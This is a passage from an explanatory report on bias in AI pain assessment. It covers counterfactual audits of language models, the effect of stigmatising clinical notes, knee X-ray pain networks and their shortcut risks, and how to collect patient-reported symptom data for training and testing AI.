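On the Q-Pain cases, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients' when the case stated race, typically by 0.03 points. When only names indicated race, 12 of 17 did so, typically by 0.02. Young and Matthews suggest that developers' further training has taught models to take care when a prompt mentions race, though they did not test this. A few hundredths of a point would make no difference to a patient. The configurations did not consistently rate either women's or men's pain higher.

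### How large a gap could the audit have missed?

A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the study is too small to detect it. To tell these apart, Young and Matthews used equivalence tests, which check whether the plausible range for a difference lies entirely within a chosen margin around zero. They set the margin at one point on the ten-point pain scale, half the change that matters to patients with chronic pain. The plausible ranges for all 574 differences in pain ratings fell within that margin.

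A one-point margin is wide enough that the trainees with more false beliefs in Hoffman's experiment, whose racial gap was about half a point, could have passed the same test. But all 238 differences in pain ratings on Q-Pain also passed with a margin of half a point, and 237 passed with a quarter of a point. The audit therefore rules out a bias as large as those trainees', at least in these cases.

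The opioid results are less precise. The first part of the audit used only the six short cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, the audit compared how often models offered an opioid and could rule out a difference of ten percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons, but a difference of five points in only 170. It would have detected a gap as wide as the 17 points between Black and White emergency patients with broken limbs. It could easily have missed a gap as small as the adjusted difference of about two points between men and women on German rescue helicopters.

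The cases may hide some bias. In all 50 Q-Pain cases the expert's answer is to offer an opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to at least 95% of White men. Clinicians' bias seems to depend on how clear the cause of the pain is, so an audit in which nearly every patient plainly needs the drug is a weak test of how models treat patients whose need is in doubt.

The format was also simpler than most real uses. Each model read one short case at a time and returned a few fixed fields with a one-sentence explanation. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not their makers' strongest at the time. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave each of the six cases the same pain rating every time, whoever the patient was.

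### The noise floor

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. The noise floor is how often a model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model reverses its opioid decision in 17% of cases when the patient changes from a White man to a Black woman. If it also reverses 17% of its decisions when someone submits the White man's case twice, the change of patient has probably had no effect.

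The table shows both rates for the four small models on the six short cases, with race and sex stated.

| Model | Opioid decision changed: same patient, asked twice | Opioid decision changed: White man compared with another identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Across the larger audit, changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did, and at most 4.2 points more often. Decisions about opioids may be especially unstable. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, a clinical AI agent changed its action in 2% of repeated prompts about moving a patient to intensive care, but in 18% of those about caution with controlled drugs.

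A noise floor shows only how often a model's answers change by chance, so researchers also need to check the direction of the changes, as Young and Matthews did when they compared average ratings. A model could change its answer equally often in both comparisons, but at random in one and always against the same group in the other.

The choice of names can also create false findings. One of the small models, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate every other identity's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names Young and Matthews used for White men. The model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh, the other White man. These differences are small enough that they could be noise, but they are a good reason to use several names for each group.

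The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. On the Q-Pain cases, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across models. The same Gemma model recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than when run as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A hospital that changes its model or supplier could change every patient's treatment without creating any gap between groups. The patients were invented and had no scores of their own, so the audit cannot show which model was closest to the truth.

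### When a note casts doubt on the patient

Models that ignore a patient's race can still respond to how a clinician writes about the patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They wrote a neutral note for each condition, then added as many as 21 stigmatising phrases that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. For example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient "is insisting" the pain is 10/10. They kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same.

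The models chose among four treatments. For the patient with sickle cell disease, these ranged from an anti-inflammatory injection to a high dose of a strong opioid. All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising phrase shifted their choices, and more phrases shifted them further. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect.

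The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because no laboratory test can confirm the condition, so the models had little evidence besides the patient's account. If so, the wording of notes will matter most for symptoms such as pain and fatigue.

Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, races and sexes, which had much less effect than the language did. In an emergency triage audit that Young and Matthews cite, mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not.

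Some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone, so tone does not account for all of the effect. In one pair, the neutral note records that discomfort limited the patient's movement in an examination, while the stigmatising version records a poor effort and omits the discomfort. In another, a patient who "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed becomes one who "frequently" overuses it. A careful doctor might also respond to these differences. This hardly matters for patients, since real clinicians who doubt someone's pain may also leave it out of the note, but it makes it harder to know what developers would need to fix.

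The researchers ran the main tests with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When they turned reasoning up for the most affected model in each condition, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less. Rewriting could not restore a fact that the stigmatising version had left out, such as the patient's discomfort.

### Real notes already differ between groups

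Every audit of this kind keeps the case the same and changes the patient's identity. In a hospital, the notes differ as well. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the notes about two patients from groups $A$ and $B$ who report the same pain. The gap between the model's ratings of them has two parts:

$$f(x_B,B) - f(x_A,A) = [f(x_B,B) - f(x_B,A)] + [f(x_B,A) - f(x_A,A)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the identity but not the note, which is what a counterfactual audit measures. The second is the effect of the difference between the notes.

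Suppose two patients each report a pain of 8. A clinician writes that the first has severe pain, and that the second claims to have severe pain but looks comfortable. A model rates the first patient's pain at 8 and the second's at 6. If researchers change the race in the second note, the model still gives a 6, so they find no bias, even though the rating is two points below what the patient reported.

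Using real cases does not avoid this problem. Young and colleagues started from real hospital notes but assigned each note to every identity in turn, so a note that a doctor had written about a White man was reused, with the same wording, for a Black woman. They found that GPT-4 and Gemini treated the same note alike across identities, which does not show that the two models would have treated Black women's own notes as they treated White men's.

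The effect of the notes could be small on average. In the Johns Hopkins study, wording that questioned the patient's credibility was rare even in notes about Black patients. A model could therefore greatly underrate the pain of patients whose notes contain such wording without creating much of an overall gap between groups. But notes can differ in other ways, including which symptoms they omit, and an audit with invented cases misses these differences unless its designers include them.

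Transcripts and patients' own messages raise a similar issue, because patients differ in how they speak and write. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, but their own audit did not test dialect. To measure the whole gap, researchers would need to run a model on notes or transcripts from real patients in different groups and compare its ratings with the patients' own scores.

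## Does training on patients' own reports close the gap?

Training on patients' own reports can narrow a gap between groups, but it has not closed one. In the best-known test, a model trained to predict patients' pain scores from knee X-rays accounted for 43% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while radiologists' grades accounted for 9%. Part of that improvement may come from patterns unrelated to knee damage, and as of late 2026 nobody seems to have repeated the racial comparison on independent patients. There are also no such reports to train on for patients who cannot describe their pain.

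### Pain that X-ray grades miss

Doctors usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no signs on the X-ray) to 4 (severe). The grade describes damage rather than pain, and Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might be making their pain worse. Or the scale might miss some of the damage in their knees, since researchers developed it decades ago in White British populations. Surgery can help with a damaged knee but not with stress, so the right treatment depends on the cause.

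Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley investigated this question. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had regular X-rays and answered a questionnaire about pain in each knee, scored from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain).

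The team trained a neural network on 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295. The network learned to predict a patient's own pain score for one knee from an X-ray of both. The team also trained it to predict the radiologist's grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

Among the 1,295 test patients, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. To see how much of this a measure of severity accounts for, the team fitted the equation

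$$\text{pain} = a + b \times \text{Black} + c \times \text{severity}$$

where "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The number $b$ is then the difference in pain between Black and other patients whose knees have the same severity. Without any measure of severity, $b$ is 10.6. With the radiologists' grades it falls to 9.7, and with the network's predictions to 6.1. The predictions therefore account for (10.6 − 6.1) ÷ 10.6, or about 43% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%.

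| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at equal radiologist's grade | Gap at equal prediction | Grade accounts for | Prediction accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

"Accounts for" is a statistical claim, not a causal one. Anything the network can detect in an X-ray that correlates with both race and pain would shrink $b$.

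The network was also poor at predicting how much pain any one patient had. *Assessing Pain Research*, a review of new methods for studying pain, mentions that the network predicted patients' reports 61% better than traditional measures. But it explained only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grades. Because its inputs are such weak predictors, its estimates stay close to the average. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, patients whose scores are 40 points worse than average would get predictions only about 7 points worse than average. So the network underrates severe pain in everyone, even though its labels came from the patients.

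This would be disastrous in a tool meant to replace asking patients about their pain, but the team meant theirs to help surgeons, who already know that the patient is in pain, judge whether the knee is the cause.

### Who would qualify for a new knee?

The team simulated how using the network's score might change access to knee replacement. They first counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient reported severe pain in it and the radiologist's grade was at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, setting the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severely damaged.

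The share of Black patients' knees that qualified doubled, from 11% to 22%. For lower-income patients, it rose from 10% to 13%. Since the total number of "severe" knees stayed the same, other knees lost that status.

Real decisions about surgery follow less rigid rules than this. Formal guidelines require only some damage on the X-ray, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. The team could not observe how surgeons decided, or whether the newly eligible patients would benefit. A new joint relieves pain by removing diseased tissue, so it would help these patients only if the network had detected such tissue. The team could not determine which features of the knee the network used.

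Doctors could also use the score against patients. Even under the new rule, 40% of Black patients' knees were severely painful but did not qualify, down from 51%. A doctor who treated the score as a test of whether pain is real would have a new but poor reason to doubt these patients, because the score predicts pain only weakly.

### Training without Black patients

The team then retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on mixed groups of the same size. The mixed networks accounted for roughly 43% of the racial gap on average, 4.9 times as much as radiologists' grades did. The network without Black patients accounted for roughly 20%, or 2.3 times as much as the grades. Removing patients with lower incomes or less education had similar effects.

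The team concludes that diverse training data helped. This is plausible, because if some kinds of painful damage are more common in Black patients, a network that has seen few examples of that damage can't learn to recognise it. But the network might instead have relied on patients' race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans. If a network can also do this from knee scans, it might learn to predict more pain for Black patients whatever the state of the joint.

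Suppose visible damage explains 2 points of the 10.6-point gap, and the network also adds 3 points to its pain prediction whenever a knee looks like a Black patient's. Within each racial group, its predictions still vary with the damage, so the equation gives them full weight and the gap falls by 5 points. The network then seems to account for 47% of the gap, although damage explains only 19%.

The team checked for this. Each one-point worsening in the prediction went with a worsening of 0.94 points in patients' own scores, or 0.83 after adjustment for race, income and education. This rules out a network that recognises only race, but the network in the example would pass the same test. However, a well-trained network that recognised race perfectly should have accounted for the whole gap, so this one can have used race only in part.

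A network trained without Black patients can't learn to add points for being Black. The 20% figure is therefore safer evidence of what the X-rays reveal about damage, though it may be too low if the network missed kinds of damage that were absent from its training data. Comparing the two types of network among Black patients only could help to choose between the explanations. Adding the same 3 points to every Black patient's prediction can't help to rank them by pain, so if the mixed network ranked them better, it must have learned something more than race.

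### Beer, beans and the clinic

Race is only one possible shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label without reflecting its medical cause. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed this using knee X-rays from the same source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They trained simple networks to predict from the X-rays which patients avoided beer (AUC 0.73) and which avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63).

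AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people. If $s_1$ is the model's score for a randomly chosen person who avoids beer, and $s_0$ its score for a randomly chosen person who drinks it, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_1 > s_0)$$

When an abstainer was paired with a non-abstainer, the network gave the abstainer the higher score 73% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.73. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

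Beer leaves no mark on a knee that could explain how a network predicts from an X-ray whether a patient abstains from it. But *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network identified, with over 95% accuracy, which clinic had taken an X-ray. Patients and their outcomes also differed between clinics. If people at one clinic drink less beer, a network that recognises the clinic's X-rays can predict abstinence without learning anything about knees, and it could predict pain in the same way.

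Removing the clue that a network uses as a shortcut may not solve the problem. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, the researchers had little success eliminating shortcuts, because a network that could no longer use one would learn another. Their networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

This doesn't prove that the pain network used a shortcut. Osteoarthritis hurts, so there was good reason to expect some signs of pain in an X-ray, but no reason to expect signs of whether a patient eats beans. The objection does mean that accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network found real signs of pain, so the case for it depends heavily on the team's checks.

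| Check on the pain network | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train it on four clinics and test it on the fifth, for each of the five | Accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for grades | Shortcuts that work at every clinic |
| Adjust for clinic, date of visit, age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking and other details | Patients' scores still worsened by 0.77 points for each point of the prediction, down from 0.94 | Anything that the study did not record |
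| Map which parts of the image affect the prediction | Mostly the joint | Irrelevant features within the joint |
| Follow patients over time | At equal starting pain, a prediction one standard deviation worse meant 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later | Lasting traits, such as poverty, that also predict future pain |

The first check is the most convincing, because recognising a clinic doesn't help a network that has never learned how much pain patients there report. The drop from 43% to 31% might mean that recognising clinics had inflated the original result, but these networks were also trained on fewer patients.

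The maps are the least convincing evidence. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in chest X-rays and photographs of the eye, warns that a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. The network that predicted bean-eating also came with maps, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls them spurious.

Knee X-rays probably contain some signs of painful damage that the usual grades miss, and these signs explain part of the racial gap. This conclusion is more modest than the one Jure Leskovec, a member of the pain team, gave Stanford HAI, and it fits the evidence better. He said that "the pain is in the knee" and argued that AI would otherwise have failed to capture it. His argument does not work, because a network has also predicted from knee X-rays whether people drink beer, which is not a property of the knee.

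### Has anyone replicated the result?

Hill, Byrum and colleagues, the Dartmouth researchers who ran the beer experiment, had earlier built their own pain model in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. They also used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so this is not an independent replication. But they cropped each image to a square around a single knee, partly to remove marks that might identify the clinic. Their model explained 14% of the variation in pain scores, close to the original model's 16%. Marks at the edge of the image therefore can't account for most of what such models detect, although a clinic's equipment may also affect the rest of the image.

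The Dartmouth model had an AUC of 0.78 for extreme pain, meaning a score below 40. At its standard setting, it flagged only 5 of the 246 knees with pain that bad. It was still right 98% of the time, because extreme pain was rare and the model nearly always predicted that there was none. A hospital could lower the model's threshold for flagging a knee to catch more cases, but this would also cause more false alarms. The model predicted meaningful pain in 404 of 710 painful knees in which radiologists had seen no damage, but at a similar pain threshold it also flagged 39% of the knees with less pain.

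Other models trained on this source perform similarly. *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* (Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicted patients' pain grades from MRI scans with an AUC of 0.72, about the same as the beer network's. AUCs for different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the similarity shows that an AUC of this size proves little.

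Dependence on a single dataset is a problem throughout this field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart-Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of models that predict how the disease will develop. All but one trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only nine tested them on independent data. The median AUC was 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external ones. Only three studies predicted worsening pain, and the review lists no external test for any of them. The review does not count a held-out clinic from the Initiative as truly independent, because all its clinics followed the same imaging protocols and quality control. That objection also applies to the pain team's best check.

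Models that predicted knee replacement had the highest median AUC, 0.87. But whether someone gets a new knee also depends on their insurance, access to care and race, so these models have the same weakness as the program that used the cost of care as a proxy for health.

Better data for a replication now exist. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes X-rays from 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, at four hospitals. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 during ordinary care, and knee pain averaged 4.7 among Black patients and 3.6 among White patients. Chavoshi (2025) used data from 17,157 of these patients to compare four kinds of network for predicting pain. The hypothesis was that general-purpose image models would do as well as networks built for the task, not that the predictions would account for the racial gap.

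To answer that question, researchers could run the original network on the Emory X-rays without retraining it. If it still accounted for around 40% of the racial gap, and radiologists' grades for around 10%, shortcuts specific to the Osteoarthritis Initiative's data could not explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the Initiative took research-quality images of a group that was about 79% White, and a network can do poorly on images from unfamiliar equipment even if it has learned real signs of disease.

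Two precautions would matter:

- The severity grades in the Emory data come from another AI model, which matched human grades 76% of the time in an earlier test on different patients. Inaccurate grades would make the pain network look better by comparison, so radiologists should grade at least a sample.
- If the network recognises race from a knee, it will probably do so in Atlanta as well. A successful replication would therefore need to include the version trained without Black patients, or a comparison within each racial group.

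The Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study is a smaller alternative, with about 4,400 patients. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) used it to test how well X-ray features distinguish knees with frequent pain from those without. The dataset includes few Black patients, so it is better suited to checking the prediction of pain than the result about race.

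### Reading pain from faces

A popular set of videos showing the faces of people with shoulder pain has three kinds of label for each clip. Which kind a model is trained on matters more than the design of its network.

Trained coders score facial movements frame by frame. The usual pain scale adds up how strongly the person lowers the brow, tightens the muscles around the eyes, wrinkles the nose or raises the upper lip, and closes the eyes. Observers also watch each clip and judge how much pain the person is in. The patients themselves rate the pain they felt during the movement.

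| Label | What it measures | What a model that copied it perfectly would still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coded facial movements | How much pain the face shows | Pain in people who show little of it |
| Observers' ratings | How much pain others infer | Any error that observers share |
| Patients' ratings | How much pain the patient reports | Differences in how patients use the scale |

Coded movements should be the easiest of the three to predict, since everything the coder used is in the picture, and patients' ratings the hardest, since two people in equal pain may make very different faces. If the coded score correlates at 0.5 with patients' own ratings, a model that reproduces the coding perfectly will too, and will explain only a quarter of the variation in reported pain.

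Training a model on observers' ratings brings back the general underrating of pain, because the doctors and nurses in Prkachin's research rated pain far too low when they saw only patients' faces.

Patients' ratings avoid this error but are scarce. The 200 videos contain tens of thousands of coded frames, but patients rated their pain on only 200 occasions. The videos also come from just 25 people, which makes another shortcut possible. If clips of the same person appear in both training and testing, a network can recognise the person and predict the amount of pain they usually report. Researchers can prevent this by testing only on people who were not in the training data, as both knee teams did, but with so few people the result will depend heavily on who is in the test. Twenty-five people are also too few to show whether a model estimates pain equally well in men and women, or in Black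 and White patients.

Even with ideal labels, a model can't detect pain that doesn't show, so it would underrate severe pain in people who keep a neutral expression. If such a patient can speak, a doctor would do better to ask them about their pain.

### Patients who cannot report

Infants and many people with advanced dementia cannot rate their own pain, so the training labels have to come from observers. They typically fill in a checklist of behaviours such as crying, grimacing, tensing the body and being hard to comfort. Software that monitors these patients continuously could be valuable, since nurses can't be at every bedside. But without the patients' own ratings to compare against, it is very hard to find out whether the software rates their pain too low.

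A model that agrees with nurses, as Kobayashi's intensive care model does, may still underrate pain, because the nurses may have missed some of it themselves.

Researchers can instead check whether a model's pain score rises during a procedure that should hurt, such as a blood test from a baby's heel, and falls after a dose of painkiller. If it does, the model is responding to something relevant, but that may be fear or the effect of being handled. It is therefore useful to compare the scores with those from a similar procedure without the needle.

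Such a test shows the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose the model's score is $M = a + kP$, where $P$ is the infant's real pain, and that the needle raises $M$ by 2 points. Then

$$k \times (\text{rise in pain}) = 2$$

If $k$ is 1, pain rose by 2 points. If $k$ is 0.5, pain rose by 4 points and the model recorded half of the increase. The data are the same in both cases, and the test can't be used to determine $a$ either, so the signed error remains unknown.

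The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If the score rises by 2 points in one group of infants and by 1 in another, the model may be less sensitive to the second group's pain, their faces may show less of it, or the needle may have hurt them less. Randomly assigning infants to the procedure would not show which explanation is right, because nobody can assign an infant to a group. Researchers can at least check whether coders who work frame by frame find the same movements in both groups. If they do, the model is responsible for any remaining difference in scores.

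Another approach is to train and test a model on people who can report their pain, then use it on people who cannot. A model for advanced dementia might learn from people with mild dementia, who can often still answer a simple question about pain. Researchers can measure the model's signed error, but only in the people who answered. Using it on the others assumes that pain looks the same on their faces, and dementia may change how people express pain as well as whether they can describe it. Researchers could test this assumption by following the same people as the disease progresses. If the link between their faces and their answers weakens while they can still answer, the assumption is probably wrong for the later stages.

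These tests can support using the score as an alarm. A rising score is a good reason to examine the patient, look for a cause and perhaps try a painkiller. A low score is much weaker evidence that the patient is comfortable, and clinicians should not use it to overrule a relative who says the patient is in pain.

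## How should patient-reported data be collected for training and testing AI?

Developers should ask patients about their symptoms before the visit, covering a short, clearly stated period, and store the answers on frequency, severity and interference with daily life separately. They should also follow up with patients who don't reply, who may be sicker than those who do. Some errors will remain whatever statistical method is used. Trials suggest that patients do better when clinicians act on their answers, but probably don't show that they live longer.

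### Which days do the answers cover?

In *Patient Versus Clinician Reported Symptoms Agreement in Advanced Metastatic Bladder Cancer Patients*, patients had treatment every three weeks and filled in the PRO-CTCAE questionnaire at those visits. The questions covered only the past seven days, so the answers would miss any side effect that came in the first two weeks after a treatment and then faded. A model trained on those answers would underestimate how hard the treatment is to live with.

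Asking only about today can miss changes in a patient's health if the questions come rarely. In *Challenges in Using Recommended Quality of Life Measures to Assess Fluctuating Health*, chemotherapy patients thought aloud while answering questionnaires about today, the past week and the past four weeks. Their answers about today did not reflect the whole treatment cycle. Patients also tended to skim the instructions, and fewer noticed the recall period when it was in a long introduction. PRO-CTCAE makes the recall period harder to overlook by putting "in the last 7 days" in the question itself.

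Daily questions can capture how symptoms vary from day to day. *Reliability and validity of PRO-CTCAE® daily reporting with a 24-hour recall period* found that 27 of the questions mostly worked acceptably when a small group of patients answered them about the past day. Asking about periods shorter than a day may add little. For chronic eye pain, *Psychometric validation of the Chronic Ocular Pain Questionnaire (COP-Q)* found only small differences between answers about the past four hours and the past 24. Weekly questions about the past week are a reasonable compromise, since they cover every day without requiring daily replies.

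Patients should fill in questionnaires before they see the clinician, because reassurance, pain treatment or bad news during the visit could change their answers. In *A study demonstrating users’ preference for the adapted-REQUITE patient-reported outcome questionnaire*, patients filled in the questionnaires after clinicians had gone through the symptoms aloud with them. That conversation may have brought the patients' answers closer to the clinicians' grades. If the developer wants two independent ratings to compare, the clinician should also grade the symptoms before seeing the patient's answers.

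### Three answers and one grade

A patient can have mild pain all day or severe pain once a week. PRO-CTCAE has separate questions on frequency, severity and interference, which distinguish these cases, but a single CTCAE grade does not. *Application of a Bayesian graded response model to characterize areas of disagreement* (Atkinson, Reeve and colleagues, 2018) compared the two systems in 940 American cancer patients. Patients and clinicians rated 13 symptoms at the same visit, and the clinicians did not see the patients' answers.

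The table covers 83 patients who answered all three pain questions at the same level and whose clinicians recorded a grade from 1 to 3.

| How the patient described the pain | Patients | Clinician's grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, mild, interferes a little | 24 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Occasional, moderate, interferes somewhat | 35 | 27 | 8 | 0 |
| Frequent, severe, interferes quite a bit | 24 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

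Grade 1 was the most common grade for the first two descriptions and nearly the most common for the third. A developer can always combine the three answers into a grade later, but can't recover them from the grade alone.

Atkinson and colleagues then fitted a model in which every rater applies cut-offs to the same underlying pain. Let $\theta$ be a patient's pain, in standard deviations above or below the average. The probability that a rater gives a score of at least $k$ is

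$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha\theta - \kappa_k)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how sharply the rater's scores respond to pain, and a larger $\kappa_k$ means it takes more pain for the rater to give a score of $k$ or higher. The rater has a 50% chance of doing so when $\theta = \kappa_k/\alpha$. For patients choosing "moderate" or worse on the severity question, that point is 1.21 ÷ 5.69, or 0.21 standard deviations above average. For a grade of 2 or more, it is 0.28 at one clinic, 1.13 at another and 1.68 at a third.

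So a grade 2 from the first clinic and a grade 2 from the third describe quite different amounts of pain, and a model trained on both learns a blend. The researchers did not know which clinician had graded which patient, so these "clinics" are approximate groups based on hospital and type of cancer.

The model is Bayesian, so it starts from loose assumptions about the cut-offs and updates them with the available ratings. This suits data in which each clinic rated only its own patients. Across the symptoms, clinicians underrated severity more as it increased. The gap reached nearly two points for fatigue two standard deviations above average, but generally stayed within one grade for pain. Few patients had symptoms that severe, and the researchers could not check how well the model fitted, so the estimates at the severe end are the least certain.

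Developers could get closer agreement between patients and clinicians by having both use the same grading criteria. The adapted-REQUITE questionnaire does this by putting the clinicians' criteria, CTCAE, into everyday language. For fatigue, patients' answers on it correlated with clinicians' grades at 0.79, compared with 0.66 for PRO-CTCAE. More patients also preferred adapted-REQUITE (54% against 22%), often because they thought it described their symptoms better.

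But the translation keeps the clinician's thresholds. In the original REQUITE question about appetite, level 1 is for people who have lost their appetite but eat normally, and level 2 is for people who have lost weight and been prescribed supplements. Someone who has almost no appetite and eats half as much as usual, but has not yet lost weight, fits neither level. If developers choose a questionnaire because its results match clinicians' ratings, they may build the error they wanted to avoid into the patients' own answers.

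### Missing answers

Imagine 100 patients. Sixty have a pain of 4 and all of them reply. Forty have a pain of 8 and only half of them reply. The average of the replies is

$$\frac{60 \times 4 + 20 \times 8}{80} = 5.0$$

but the true average is (60 × 4 + 40 × 8) ÷ 100, or 5.6.

If all 100 patients have identical records, a model trained on the replies will learn to predict 5.0, which is 0.6 too low on average. Testing it on other patients who replied won't reveal this error, because the test also leaves out patients who didn't reply.

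Missing replies are less of a problem if the record shows who is in severe pain. Suppose everyone with a pain score of 8 is in hospital and everyone else is at home. The model can then learn each group's score correctly, and the developer can correct the average by counting each hospital reply twice. This works only if the hospital patients who reply are in as much pain as those who don't. If the developer knows nothing about the 20 patients who didn't reply, their scores could be anything from 0 to 10, so the true average could be anything from 4.0 to 6.0.

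The bladder cancer study shows how quickly the number of replies can fall. Of 40 patients enrolled, 31 completed the first questionnaire. By the last scheduled one, 13 patients remained in the study and nine replied, which is 69% of those remaining but only 22.5% of those enrolled. The researchers describe completion as stable, which is fair if one counts only the patients who remained. But people often leave cancer studies because they have become too ill to continue or have died, so a model trained on the late answers would mostly learn how the healthier patients felt.

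In the study, researchers also counted a symptom as absent if a clinician returned the form but left that symptom blank, whereas they did not fill in patients' missing answers. This difference may account for some of the gap between patients' and clinicians' reports.

A blank answer sometimes means zero. In Atkinson's study, patients who said they never vomited were not asked how severe the vomiting was. The average frequency score was 0.29, so at least 71% of patients answered "never", but the average severity among those asked was 1.51, between mild and moderate. A developer who dropped the blanks would train only on patients who vomited.

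This skipping probably distorted the agreement figures too. Kappas between patients' severity scores and clinicians' grades ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 for the eight symptoms where the frequency question came first, and from 0.25 to 0.41 for the five where everyone answered the severity question. The comparisons for the first eight left out patients without the symptom, on whom agreement is easiest. The data should therefore have separate codes for "not asked", "declined to answer" and "did not reply".

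Some researchers count a missing answer as a sign that the patient got worse. *Association Between Patient-Reported Outcomes and Overall Survival in Patients with Advanced NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, grouped patients who had no score with patients whose scores had worsened. That may be sensible when few answers are missing, as was the case there, but using this grouping as a training label would teach a model to treat patients who didn't answer for unrelated reasons, such as a lost phone, as having worsened.

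It is better to follow up with patients who do not reply than to go without their answers. In PRO-TECT, an American trial of weekly symptom reporting, patients completed 91.5% of the surveys. According to Oncology Nursing News' *PRO-TECT Trial Shows That ePROs May Be Feasibly Implemented*, the investigators thought this was probably because staff phoned anyone who had not replied within 72 hours.

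Developers should also record who answered, because carers' answers are proxy ratings, which have errors of their own. The ASCO Post's *Symptom-Monitoring App Helps Patients With Advanced Cancer Maintain Quality of Life* describes one app, SUPPORT+, that lets carers fill in the questionnaire.

### Does a question work alike in every group?

A question shows differential item functioning if people from two groups who are equally ill tend to answer it differently. For example, a translator might translate "run down" as a phrase that means "ill". Tired people who don't feel ill would then score lower in the translated version.

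To test for this, researchers compare people who gave similar answers to the other questions. Suppose that among people who total 12 on the rest of a fatigue questionnaire, English speakers average 3.0 on this question and Spanish speakers average 2.2. Spanish speakers then score 0.8 points too low on the translated question for their level of fatigue. In the formula above, this means $\kappa_k$ differs between the languages. The developer can rewrite the question, drop it or estimate separate cut-offs for each language.

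The test can miss a bias that affects every question. If Spanish speakers chose lower numbers on every question for the same level of fatigue, their totals would fall too and the groups would still match, so the bias would look exactly like a real difference in fatigue. Researchers need outside evidence to detect this. They can ask both groups to score the same written descriptions of tired people, or randomly assign bilingual patients to one language version or the other.

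A developer who skips these checks could mistake a translation problem for a biased model. If a model estimated fatigue accurately in both languages, it would seem to overrate Spanish speakers' fatigue when compared with the faulty Spanish answers. The data developers usually have may not help, because many studies enrol speakers of only one language. Atkinson's study and the adapted-REQUITE study included only people who knew English.

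### When a patient's standard changes

Illness can change what a patient means by a given score. After a month in intensive care, for example, a patient might rate an ordinary day higher than they would have before. Researchers call this response shift.

One way to look for it is to ask patients to rate their earlier state again. Suppose a woman scores her fatigue as 5 before chemotherapy and 5 three months later. When a researcher asks her again how tired she was before treatment, she says 2, because she has since learned what exhaustion feels like. The change in her scores then has two parts:

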